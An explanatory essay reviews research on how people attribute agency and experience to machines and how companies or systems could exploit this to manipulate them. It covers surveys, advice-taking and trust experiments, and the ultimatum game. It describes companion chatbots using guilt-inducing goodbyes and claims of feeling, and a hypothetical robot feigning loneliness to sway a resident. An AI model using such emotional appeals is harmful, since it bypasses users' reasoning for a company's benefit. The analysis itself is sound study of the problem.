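# How machines can exploit perceived agency to manipulate people

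## What is perceived agency, and when does influence become manipulation?

Perceived agency is the capacity to plan, decide and act that a person attributes to a machine, whether or not the machine has it. People attribute agency to robots, chatbots and self-driving cars, and then often treat them as they would treat a person, for example by taking their word for things or feeling bad about being rude to them. The worry is that a machine, or whoever runs it, can exploit this habit.

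In a well-known case from 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine held long conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue it plausibly). LaMDA's output included statements that it was aware of its own existence and felt "happy or sad at times". Lemoine came to believe that it was conscious and went public. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) recounts that he sought legal representation for the model's interests and that Google ended his employment. Nothing suggests that anybody designed LaMDA to win an advocate, but cases where somebody does design a system for that purpose are more troubling.

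Attributing agency is half of what psychologists call mind perception. The other half is perceived experience, a person's belief that a machine can feel things such as pain or affection. Anthropomorphism is broader, since it covers attributing any human characteristic, such as a gender or a personality, to something that is not human. Perceived capability is separate from these and means how competent a person believes a machine to be at a task. Someone can think a chess program is unbeatable while believing it has no wants or feelings.

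### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked whether people rank minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. They presented thirteen characters on a website, including a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and the social robot Kismet (a social robot interacts with people through speech, gaze or gesture). In each survey, the respondent compared every pair of characters, 78 pairs in all, on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys on 18 capacities and six personal judgments. They then averaged the ratings for each character and looked at which capacities tended to be rated high or low together.

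The capacities fell into two clusters, named experience and agency. Experience mainly covered hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while agency included self-control, morality, memory and planning. God scored high on agency and low on experience, which a single scale could not represent.

Respondents' views on how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with its perceived agency (0.82) than with its perceived experience (0.22). Their reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with its perceived experience (0.85) than with its perceived agency (0.26). People may therefore blame a machine that seems to have agency and pity one that seems to feel, and anyone who wants to exploit the impression of a mind can choose which of the two to encourage.

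The two-factor model is less tidy than its fame suggests. Experience alone accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists how strongly each capacity belongs to each factor, and several belong almost equally to both. Consciousness, for example, loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the two-part conclusion premature and proposed a division into body, heart and mind. The two-factor model still works well enough for machines, because people separate agency from experience most sharply when judging them.

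The 2007 respondents already did so, placing Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience about level with a dead person's, according to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025). For that paper, Ladak and colleagues had 975 US residents rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, got the highest agency rating of any machine, 39, about level with a chicken. An adult human got 94 and a rock 4. The two-sentence description that participants read mentioned Cicero's "deceptive strategies", so being good at deception apparently counts towards perceived agency, or at least doesn't count against it. Among the machines, a robot puppy called Jennie got the lowest rating for agency, 22, but the highest for experience, 17.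 Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

The 2007 respondents compared characters in pairs, while the later participants rated different machines on an absolute scale, so the drop from chimpanzee to chicken should not be read as a decline. People in both surveys also judged the machines from a picture and a few lines of text, without meeting them, and the text may have influenced their judgments considerably. Gray and colleagues introduced Kismet as a robot that "perceives a variety of natural social signals" and delivers "his own signals" back, which comes close to calling it an agent.

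### Why people see agents in machines

The tendency is much older than current chatbots. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which most histories count as the first chatbot. It matched patterns in what users typed and turned their own words back into questions, yet users credited it with understanding. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, quotes Weizenbaum's 1976 description of this as "powerful delusional thinking".

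In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford offered a less clinical explanation under the slogan "computers are social actors". They argued that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human. Social cues therefore trigger social responses automatically, whatever the person believes about the source, so no delusion is needed. If they are right, even people who deny that a computer has feelings should be polite to one.

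Nass and colleagues tested this in 1994, and Heyselaar (2023) describes the procedure in detail and repeats it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A student sat at a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test on them, scored the test and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. The reasoning was that people soften their criticism of someone when that person is the one asking for it. With ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. *Talking body* summarises related experiments in which people viewed a computer more favourably when the experimenters labelled it a teammate, and preferred computers that flattered them.

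Heyselaar ran the politeness study again in 2022 with 132 participants. Both groups gave an average of 5.7.

Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it. That may be right, but the data allow other explanations. With ten students per group, the original result could have been a fluke or a large overestimate of a small effect. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants who are used to cloud-connected devices assumed the two computers shared their ratings, and so were polite to both. Both groups in 2022 scored like the polite group of 1994, which offers some support for this, though comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is unreliable.

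The failed replication is weak evidence about chatbots. The 1994 procedure deliberately removed social cues. The computer had no voice or picture and called itself "this computer", never "I". Chatbots, by contrast, routinely speak in the first person. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes this argument and predicts that the original effect will hold for large language models, but this has not yet been shown.

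Nass's account treats the response as universal. *On Seeing Human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes three factors to explain why it varies. The first is how readily knowledge about people comes to mind. People know firsthand what being human is like, so they use that knowledge to interpret things they don't understand well, and a face or a voice makes this easier. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which grows when a machine behaves erratically. The third is the need for company, which predicts that lonely people will see minds in things more than people with plenty of friends do. The theory fits Heyselaar's null result fairly well, since by 2022 nearly everybody understood what a desktop computer does well enough that they didn't need to interpret it in human terms. It also implies that some people, at some moments, are much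 more open to the impression than others.

### Which cues raise the impression

Designers can largely control how human a machine seems, though they can do little about a user's loneliness. Movement is the oldest cue, and *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (Jackson and Williams, 2021) reviews work in which natural-looking movement and gaze affected how much agency people attributed to robots. Voice and naming matter too. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites driving experiments in which people trusted a car more if it had a name, a gender and a voice, although none of these affects how well the car drives.

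*AI models as consciousness attributors* reports a survey on dialogue with language models in which self-reflection and emotional expression contributed more to perceived consciousness than apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives examples of such cues, including hedges like "I might be wrong", an emotional tone, and autobiographical references. A designer could add any of these with a line of instructions, but their effect is not reliable. In the survey on dialogue, a given cue made the model seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others. Shevlin describes an international survey by the Global Dialogues project in which people who had thought their chatbot conscious pointed to adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, more than to plain statements of empathy.

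What people hear about a machine can also lead them to attribute a mind to it, even when the machine itself hasn't changed. The clearest evidence comes from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 US adults without expertise in computing to watch one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how the models learn. They differed in one section, which presented the models as machines with an internal mechanism, as tools for getting things done, or as potential companions. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

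The companion video raised the average to 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. Averages rose for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47), but stayed near the bottom of the scale for physiological ones (1.14 against 1.12). To check whether participants were just repeating the video, Chen and colleagues dropped the five capacities it had mentioned, and the effect remained. It also appeared in a second sample of 604 people in August 2025. The effect is modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but participants saw only a few minutes of video from a stranger, while real users get the message for months from the company that sells the product.

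People who had watched the companion video attributed more mind to the models than people who had watched the tool video, but they trusted the models' output less (4.31 against 4.77). This complicates any simple account of how machines exploit perceived agency.

Peters points out that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot (one offered as a friend, partner or confidant), market it as "emotionally intelligent" and as something that "cares", while a help page on the same site says it is not a sentient being. Peters calls this strategic pretence. The company implies that Replika has a mind where that attracts users, but can point to its denial if anyone asks. Shevlin makes the broader point that the recent wave of mind attribution results largely from deliberate decisions to make systems humanlike, and that blaming confused users overlooks this.

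### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

Published figures for how many people attribute consciousness to AI range from a tenth to two-thirds, and most of the variation comes from how the question is asked. The top figure comes from a 2023 survey of 300 US residents, which the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) announced with the words "Most people say yes". But that figure includes everyone who answered above the very bottom of the scale. When Colombatto and colleagues put the same question to 410 US adults in the summer of 2024, 57% answered above the bottom, most of them declining to rule consciousness out, and the median answer was 6 out of 100.

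Survey results vary with the wording of the question. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 US adults in May 2024 for the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5%, and among 582 AI researchers it was 1%. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey in which 10% believed that ChatGPT was sentient. In the Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. This last result seems the most relevant to manipulation, since someone could exploit a belief that lasts only an evening. The US figures date from 2024 or earlier, and people have since had about two more years of using far more fluent systems, so those figures are a weak guide to what people believe today.

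Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that a person can express by saying "it's conscious", from giving the answer that seems expected in a survey, through make-believe and half-belief, to delusion. These attitudes differ in how far the person would act on the claim. But influence may not require sincere belief. Peters notes that a user can honestly deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one, and *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none. If so, counting only the people who believe a machine is conscious would underestimate how many people it could influence.

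All of these surveys concern consciousness, which is mostly a matter of perceived experience. People rate ChatGPT much higher on capacities closer to agency. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' survey gave it an average of 59 out of 100 on ten capacities such as reasoning, planning, deciding and memory, but only 12 on ten such as fear, guilt and happiness. Ladak and colleagues recorded much lower agency scores for every machine they studied, but their two questions asked about working towards goals and about self-control, and their participants rated cats and chimpanzees alongside the machines. People seem much more willing to accept that ChatGPT knows and reasons than that it governs itself.

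### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

A machine that people take for an agent can influence them in legitimate ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, usefully defines the different kinds of influence. Rational persuasion uses facts and arguments that the person is free to examine and reject. Manipulation circumvents or degrades the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion forcibly restricts the person's options but leaves their reasoning alone. Nudging changes how the options are arranged.

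Suppose a care home uses a robot to get a resident to take a daily walk. If the robot gives the doctor's reasons and answers questions about them, that is rational persuasion. If it falsely tells the resident that the doctor will stop visiting people who stay indoors, that is deception. Locking the television until the resident has been out is coercion, and leaving the resident's shoes by the door is a nudge. Suppose instead that the robot lowers its head and says it will be lonely if the resident stays in. The resident has the same options and the same medical reasons to walk as before, but gets up out of pity for something that probably feels nothing.

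Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. Whether it also causes outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and whether the result goes against the person's interests. The lonely robot causes process harm but no outcome harm, because the walk does the resident good. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes. Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it probably wouldn't prohibit what the lonely robot does.

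The word "deliberately" in their definition is awkward here, because part of the dispute is whether a robot or a language model deliberates about anything. Sometimes a human obviously had the intention, such as the manager who ordered the lonely line. But a developer who trains a chatbot to keep people talking may end up with guilt-inducing goodbyes that nobody asked for. It seems better to judge the influence by how it works on the person and to consider intention separately, when deciding whom to blame.

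A false impression of a mind adds to the tricks advertisers already know mainly by giving people reasons that would be good ones if the impression were true. Between people, it is sensible to keep a promise, to spare someone's feelings, or to give weight to the judgment of a friend who has nothing to gain. Someone who believes that a chatbot has feelings can decide to stay up another hour with it, and the only flaw in their reasoning is that premise. This is ordinary deception, except that one false belief can support unusually many conclusions. If Nass was right about automatic responses, people can also give way to a machine they know feels nothing, in which case the influence bypasses their reasoning without any false belief. Warning labels should help correct the false belief but do little to prevent the automatic response.

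The impression of agency also hides the people behind the machine. When a companion chatbot asks a user not to leave, the request serves the company, but the user is thinking about the chatbot's feelings. Ladak and colleagues found that participants held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible as a chimpanzee, and they raise the concern that the more responsibility people assign to a machine, the less they may assign to its developers.

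One objection is that the impression of agency may not be wholly false. Shevlin takes seriously the view that language models are minimal cognitive agents, to which people can properly attribute limited states resembling beliefs and desires. Perceived agency is therefore harder to call an error than perceived experience, for which, as Peters reports, most experts see little or no evidence in current chatbots. Humanlike design also has legitimate uses. Colombatto and colleagues cite findings that facelike features help students learn. A rough test that allows for both points is whether the machine would still influence the person if they learned how it works and who runs it. The doctor's reasons would still persuade them, but the lonely robot's appeal would not, or should not. The test gives a less certain answer in a case Shevlin describes, that of the TV producer Rob Burley, who formed an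 intense friendship with "Tom", an instance of the chatbot Claude. Tom asked for his "recognition that consciousness can emerge in forms you did not expect". Burley knew that Tom was a chatbot, but he could not look up whether any mental state lay behind the request.

### Other meanings of agency

The word "agency" has at least two more uses in this literature, which causes confusion. Roboticists often use it for something the machine actually has. Jackson and Williams counted at least 45 papers using "social agency" or "social agent" at a single robotics conference between 2011 and 2020, often without a definition. They propose that an agent is anything interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and that a social agent is one whose actions can affirm or threaten somebody's "face", roughly their standing in the eyes of others. People could see rich agency in a puppet that doesn't meet this definition,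 or take a robot that does meet it for a toy.

Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean a person's feeling of causing and controlling their own actions and the results. This is different from seeing agency in a machine. A driver whose car corrects the steering may feel less responsible for the turn without thinking the car has a mind, and someone arguing with a robot may see it as a determined opponent while feeling fully in charge of their own side. The sense of agency gives manipulators another way to influence people, because a person who wrongly feels that a choice was their own has no reason to look for an influence behind it.

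### How experiments measure influence

The standard experiment on advice-taking has a person answer a question, hear the machine's answer, and answer again. When the answers are numbers, researchers compute

advice-taking = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 200 beans, a robot says 300, and the person settles on 225. Their advice-taking score is (225 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.25, because they moved a quarter of the way toward the robot's answer. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they settled halfway, and 1 means they adopted it. The score falls below 0 if they move away from the advice and rises above 1 if they move past it. It is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. For example, someone who starts at 298, hears 300 and ends on 301 scores 1.5 after shifting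 by only three beans.

When the task is a choice, researchers count how often people change their answers. In 40 trials, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them ChatGPT's supposed choice. The advice conflicted with the participant's answer on 39% of trials, and participants changed their answer on 58% of those. Going along with several machines that give the same answer is usually called conformity.

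Neither measure shows whether taking the advice was wise. In that experiment the advice was right 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants were on their own, so their frequent switching left their accuracy unchanged. A high score indicates overtrust only if people rely on the machine more than its reliability warrants, which can't be determined without measuring that reliability. A high score does even less to establish manipulation, because a person can have excellent reasons to fully adopt the machine's answer.

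The advice attributed to ChatGPT actually came from earlier human participants, whose answers the experimenters replayed under its name. This let them control exactly what everybody saw. Much of the research on robots uses a live version of this method, the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe acts by itself. The operator might listen through a microphone and choose the robot's next line from a list, while the participant in another room sees a robot that appears to follow the conversation.

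The Wizard-of-Oz method suits this subject unusually well because it creates the perception of agency. It let researchers study how people would treat a socially fluent robot years before anyone could build one. But a human operator supplies the timing and tact, and a good operator may be more persuasive than any software of the day would have been. A Wizard-of-Oz result from 2010 therefore provides evidence about how people respond to a machine they take for an agent, but almost none about what the robots of 2010 could have done on their own.

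## Are people easier to influence when they see a mind in a machine?

In the experiment on country populations by Colombatto and colleagues, participants who credited ChatGPT with more reasoning and planning took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling took slightly less. Experiments in which researchers change how much of a mind people see in a machine also suggest that perceived agency increases trust, but most of them are small, and they rarely measure anything close to manipulation.

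### Advice under ChatGPT's name

All 410 participants answered the population questions, with advice attributed to ChatGPT, and rated ChatGPT's mind. The order of the two tasks was random. The ratings covered consciousness and two groups of ten capacities. One group, which includes planning, deciding and memory, measures what Colombatto and colleagues call intelligence, which is close to perceived agency. The other, which includes fear and happiness, measures perceived experience.

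Participants switched their answer in 58% of the cases where the advice conflicted with it, although the advice was no more accurate than they were. Those who happened to get better advice didn't follow it noticeably more often, and switching didn't decline over the session (57% in the first 20 trials, 60% in the last 20). Since the quality of the advice made so little difference, participants probably relied mostly on what they already believed about ChatGPT.

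People who attributed more consciousness to the machine weren't more likely to take its advice. The correlation between the two was −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. A negative correlation that weak is hard to distinguish from none, but Colombatto and colleagues calculated that the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

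The paper reports a regression in which advice-taking rose with perceived intelligence (a coefficient of 0.31) and fell with perceived experience (−1.04), with each estimate taking the other rating into account. The two coefficients can't be compared directly because the model also lets the ratings interact. Colombatto and colleagues describe the link with intelligence as strong and the link with experience as weak. They suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased, and so discount what it says about facts. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that people who had watched a video presenting language models as companions trusted the models' output less.

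Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT also said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more often. This is possibly because some people give high numbers on any scale, which makes two sets of ratings correlate even if neither affects what people do. Reported trust in ChatGPT on this particular task did correlate with advice-taking, at 0.58. But researchers who measured only consciousness ratings and general trust would have had misleading evidence that people who think a chatbot is conscious are more likely to do what it recommends.

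### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

None of this shows that perceived agency made anybody follow ChatGPT's advice. The biggest problem is that the intelligence scale mixes agency with perceived capability. It includes "knowing" and "intelligence" as well as planning and deciding. Someone who thinks ChatGPT knows a lot of geography has a good reason to take its advice on populations, whether or not they think it has a mind.

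Taking ChatGPT's advice could also lead people to see it as more intelligent. A participant who has just changed a dozen answers on its advice may rate it as intelligent because that makes sense of what they did. The average intelligence rating was about the same whichever task came first (60 for people who had already seen the advice, 58 for those who hadn't), so this effect probably wasn't large overall.

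Or something else could influence both. People who often used digital assistants such as Siri took more advice, so perhaps enthusiasm for technology raises both advice-taking and opinions of ChatGPT's intelligence. The negative link with experience has the same weakness. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, but this could be because of what they believed about its mind or because they differ from other people in some other way. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change people's impressions of the machine and see whether their behaviour changes too.

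### One sentence about a robot

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, did this with two economic games. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to a partner, who has no say in the matter. The player gets nothing back, so the gift is a rough measure of generosity. The trust game starts in the same way, but the experimenters triple whatever the player sends, and the partner then decides how much to return. If the player starts with E, sends x and gets back a share r of the tripled amount, they end up with

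E − x + 3rx

Sending money therefore pays off only if the partner returns more than a third of what it receives, and the amount sent is a rough measure of trust.

In late 2021, 730 US participants played both games for bonus money with six robots, each represented by a picture of a face. The faces ranged from very machine-like to very humanlike. Participants gave more in the dictator game to robots with higher average ratings for experience, and sent more in the trust game to those with higher average ratings for agency. Perceived experience accounted for 91% of the variation in giving, and perceived agency for 65% of the variation in trust. These percentages seem to describe differences between only six averages, one for each face, so they are weak evidence of how individuals behave. The faces also differed in more than their apparent minds. Oudah and colleagues acknowledge that the most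 humanlike face may simply have been the most attractive.

Oudah and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in March 2024, with 150 new participants, in which they kept the robot's picture constant and varied its written description. They described the robot as capable or not capable of feeling pain, and as capable or not capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control". In the dictator game, participants gave more to robots that could supposedly feel pain, whether or not these could also plan. In the trust game, they sent more to robots that could supposedly plan, whether or not these could feel pain. The researchers repeated the procedure with a fairly machine-like face and a fairly humanlike one, and the face made no detectable difference once participants had a description.

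Because only a few words changed, this is better evidence than any correlation that perceived agency affects trust. It's less clear why the wording had this effect. Participants who read that a robot can't plan or control itself might guess what the experimenters expect and act accordingly. They might also sensibly reason that such a robot can't decide to return the money, and so be responding partly to what they think it can do. But the ability to plan isn't evidence of good intentions, since a robot programmed to keep every cent would need it too. Participants apparently gave more weight to the robot's ability to choose than to the possibility that it would choose badly.

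A similar experiment suggests that descriptions of agency also affect how people judge a machine after something has gone wrong. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, gave UK participants a description of "Alice", who was either a human or one of four machines with high or low agency and high or low experience. The 625 people whose responses they kept then judged what Alice did in nine scenarios, such as swerving to avoid a falling tree and injuring a pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues modelled how wrong an action seemed (W) in terms of how harmful it seemed (H) and how intentional it seemed (I):

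W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

Harm counted for more in people's moral judgments when Alice was a machine (B₁ = 0.334, against 0.204 for a human), and intention counted for less (B₂ = 0.216, against 0.372). Describing the machine as having more agency moved these judgments closer to those people made about a human, but describing it as having more experience did not. So a company whose machine has caused an accident might benefit if people see the machine as an agent that meant no harm. The experiment didn't test whether people would do what Alice asked.

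### Names, voices and faces

People usually aren't told what kind of mind a machine has, so they infer one from its design. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features, suggested when to use them and announced what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris, and a recorded female voice gave the explanations from nearly the same script. After about six minutes, participants rated the car. They then drove a second course, where another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be unavoidable.

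People with Iris trusted their car more than people with the nameless self-driving car did, on a measure that combined questionnaire answers with physical reactions to the crash. The difference was about half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect in psychology. It came mainly from the physical reactions, since people with Iris had a smaller rise in heart rate and looked less startled. On the questionnaire alone, the two groups didn't differ significantly. In the ChatGPT experiment, by contrast, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust but didn't act on it.

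The two results don't necessarily conflict, because staying calm in a crash is different from following advice. Iris suggested when to use the self-driving features, but the measures of trust didn't include whether people followed those suggestions. A pleasant recorded voice might also have relaxed people even if they attributed no mind to the car. Waytz and colleagues found that people who rated the car as more humanlike trusted it more, and that this statistically accounted for the effect of the design. But they measured human-likeness by asking how smart the car was and how well it could anticipate events, sense its surroundings and plan a route, and people could have read all of these as questions about driving ability. The analysis also included the ordinary car, so part of the result may reflect the difference between a car that can drive itself and one that can't.

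The finding about blame is more worrying. Participants rated how responsible the car, its designers and the company were for the crash, and how much they would deserve punishment for a similar one. People with Iris gave lower ratings than people with the nameless self-driving car, although both cars used the same technology and had the same accident. The crash was clearly the other driver's fault, and Waytz and colleagues suggest that people excuse a seemingly thoughtful driver for something it couldn't have prevented. They didn't test a crash that was the car's fault.

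Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, separated a machine's appearance from its behaviour. They measured whether people's attention follows a machine's gaze, which is a more basic kind of influence than taking its advice. A face on a screen looked left or right, and half a second later a letter appeared on one side. Participants had to identify the letter as quickly as possible. If their attention had followed the gaze, they would be faster when the letter appeared where the face was looking. One face was a blend of 80% human and 20% robot, and the other was the reverse. For about half of the 63 students in the analysis, both faces looked towards the letter on 80% of trials. For the rest, both faces did so on 50% of trials, so the gaze didn't help predict where the letter would appear.

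Students rated the humanlike face much higher than the robotic one for having a mind (6.18 out of 8, against 3.14), but didn't follow its gaze detectably more. Looking where the face looked saved them 26.4 milliseconds when its gaze was a reliable guide and 15.4 milliseconds when it wasn't, but reliability didn't significantly change how much mind they saw in the face. Perhaps the students had just learned to use a helpful signal, and would have done the same with an arrow.

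Abubshait and Wiese also doubt that the ratings they collected reflected a real impression of a mind. Someone who gives a picture 6 out of 8 may only mean that it looks like the sort of thing that has a mind. The same doubt applies to nearly all the ratings in this field, including people's ratings of ChatGPT.

### A robot concierge

In *A study on the influence of service robots' level of anthropomorphism*, Abdi, Tojib and colleagues (2022) tested a situation closer to everyday life. Participants imagined being tourists in a new city and asked a robot concierge in a virtual hotel lobby what to see. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to follow its recommendations.

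In a first study of 89 people, those who met an android, a robot designed to look as human as possible, gave an average of 5.97. Those who met Pepper, a robot with a head and arms but an obviously mechanical look, gave 5.19. A study in which 168 people watched videos found a smaller difference between the android and a tablet screen (5.95 against 5.48). Abdi and colleagues then compared the android with Pepper again in a study of 122 people, and the difference almost disappeared (5.64 against 5.53).

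This shouldn't be very surprising, given how small the initial study was. Its p-value was 0.02, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in fifty if the robots really had the same influence. Even if the true effect were as large as the measured one, a repeat of the same size would fail to reach statistical significance about a third of the time. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies usually reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. The difference in overall trust between Iris and the nameless car had the same p-value, so it calls for the same caution.

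Abdi and colleagues nevertheless argue that perceived mind matters, through a chain of smaller effects. In the last study, participants attributed more mind to the android than to Pepper (0.79 points), those who attributed more mind found the robot more persuasive (0.43 points for each point of perceived mind), and those who found it more persuasive were more willing to follow it (0.40 points for each point of persuasiveness). Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of

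0.79 × 0.43 × 0.40 ≈ 0.14

This is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the experimenters controlled only which robot people met. They measured perceived mind and persuasiveness with questionnaires, so the link between the two is correlational and has the same problems as the ChatGPT study. People who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything highly.

In the video study, participants attributed more mind to a concierge that spoke than to one that communicated through text, but they were no more willing to follow its recommendations. This result counts against the idea that people are easier to influence when they see a mind in a machine. Participants in all three studies had nothing at stake, because the sights were fictional.

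### Pooled results

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, can partly make up for small samples, but those on robots mostly concern humanlike design in general and don't isolate perceived agency. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) found that humanlike design had a medium-sized benefit overall but none for task performance, and that the benefit depended heavily on the setting. The overall figure averages many kinds of outcome, mostly about how people perceive robots, so it doesn't estimate how much more often people obey a humanlike robot.

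Other meta-analyses also concentrate on attitudes. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. People liked robots more as the robots became more humanlike, at least from low to medium levels. Too few studies had used robots that look almost human to properly test the "uncanny valley", the idea that liking drops sharply for such robots. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021) found that the effect of human-likeness on customers' intention to use a robot depended on the robot's apparent gender and the type of service.

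Because of this variation, a single average is a poor predictor of how a particular design will affect people. The variation is also consistent with the experiments above, since a human face, a voice and a claim about self-control may all make a machine seem more like a person but don't give people the same reasons to rely on it.

### Does the effect last?

In nearly all of these experiments, people were new to the machine and spent less than an hour with it. Abubshait and Wiese asked students to rate how much of a mind a humanlike face and a robotic face seemed to have, before and after 160 trials with each. The gap between the two ratings shrank from about 3 points to 1.7. Ratings for the humanlike face fell, perhaps because its eyes moved unnaturally, while ratings for the robotic face rose. An impression based on appearance may therefore fade quickly once people see how a machine behaves.

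This is reassuring about an android in a hotel lobby, but less so about chatbots. The faces in that experiment only looked left and right, so people had little to go on after their first impression. A chatbot that remembers a user's problems and responds sensibly to them keeps providing new evidence of agency, and the impression might well grow with use. The driving study and the games can't settle whether it does, and the ChatGPT study, run in the summer of 2024, used a list of fixed answers instead of a conversation.

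### Trust is not yet manipulation

Even strong evidence that perceived agency increases trust wouldn't show that it helps anyone manipulate people, because the machine may deserve the extra trust. Relaxing in a self-driving car is reasonable if the car drives well, and some people trust such cars too little. Giving the car a voice that increases their trust might help them, though it would be better if they relaxed because of the car's safety record.

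A test for manipulation would need to have the machine recommend something that is bad for the person, and check whether the impression of agency makes them more likely to do it. It would also need to keep perceived capability constant, so that people weren't simply following a machine that seemed competent. In the ChatGPT experiment, the advice was as good as the participants' own answers, so following it didn't harm them on average. In the robot concierge experiment, there was no reason for the robot to recommend one sight over another.

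The games come closest to showing exploitation. The sentence saying that the robots on the screen could feel pain was almost certainly false, and it led participants to give away more money than they otherwise would have. They would presumably have kept that money if they had known the truth. The trust game is harder to judge because sending money to a robot can be a good investment, so whether participants were exploited depends on how much the robot was programmed to return.

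## Can a machine gain influence by seeming to have no intentions?

People are careful with a salesperson partly because they know the salesperson wants a sale. Someone who thinks a machine wants nothing may not be careful, and may accept a price they would refuse from a person or tell the machine something they would not tell a person. A manipulator would then benefit from low perceived agency, the reverse of what happened in the trust game. There is decent evidence that people take bad treatment less personally when it comes from a machine, but it is much less clear whether they accept worse deals as a result.

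### Unfair offers

Economists often study reactions to unfairness with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of $2 out of $10 therefore costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8.

In the ultimatum game, people who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* reports that responders tend to reject offers below 30% of the total. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

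A responder who turns down $2 might dislike the unequal split itself, or might want to punish the proposer for choosing it. Only the second motive requires someone to have intended the offer. To separate the two, Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, let proposers choose some offers and had a computer choose others. Responders rejected an unfair offer more often when a person had chosen it over a fair one than when the computer had chosen it. *Fairness is based on quality, not just quantity* also concludes that people reject offers partly to punish the other player, but some of its participants still turned down an unequal offer from a computer. So removing the intention seems to remove only some of people's resistance to unfair offers.

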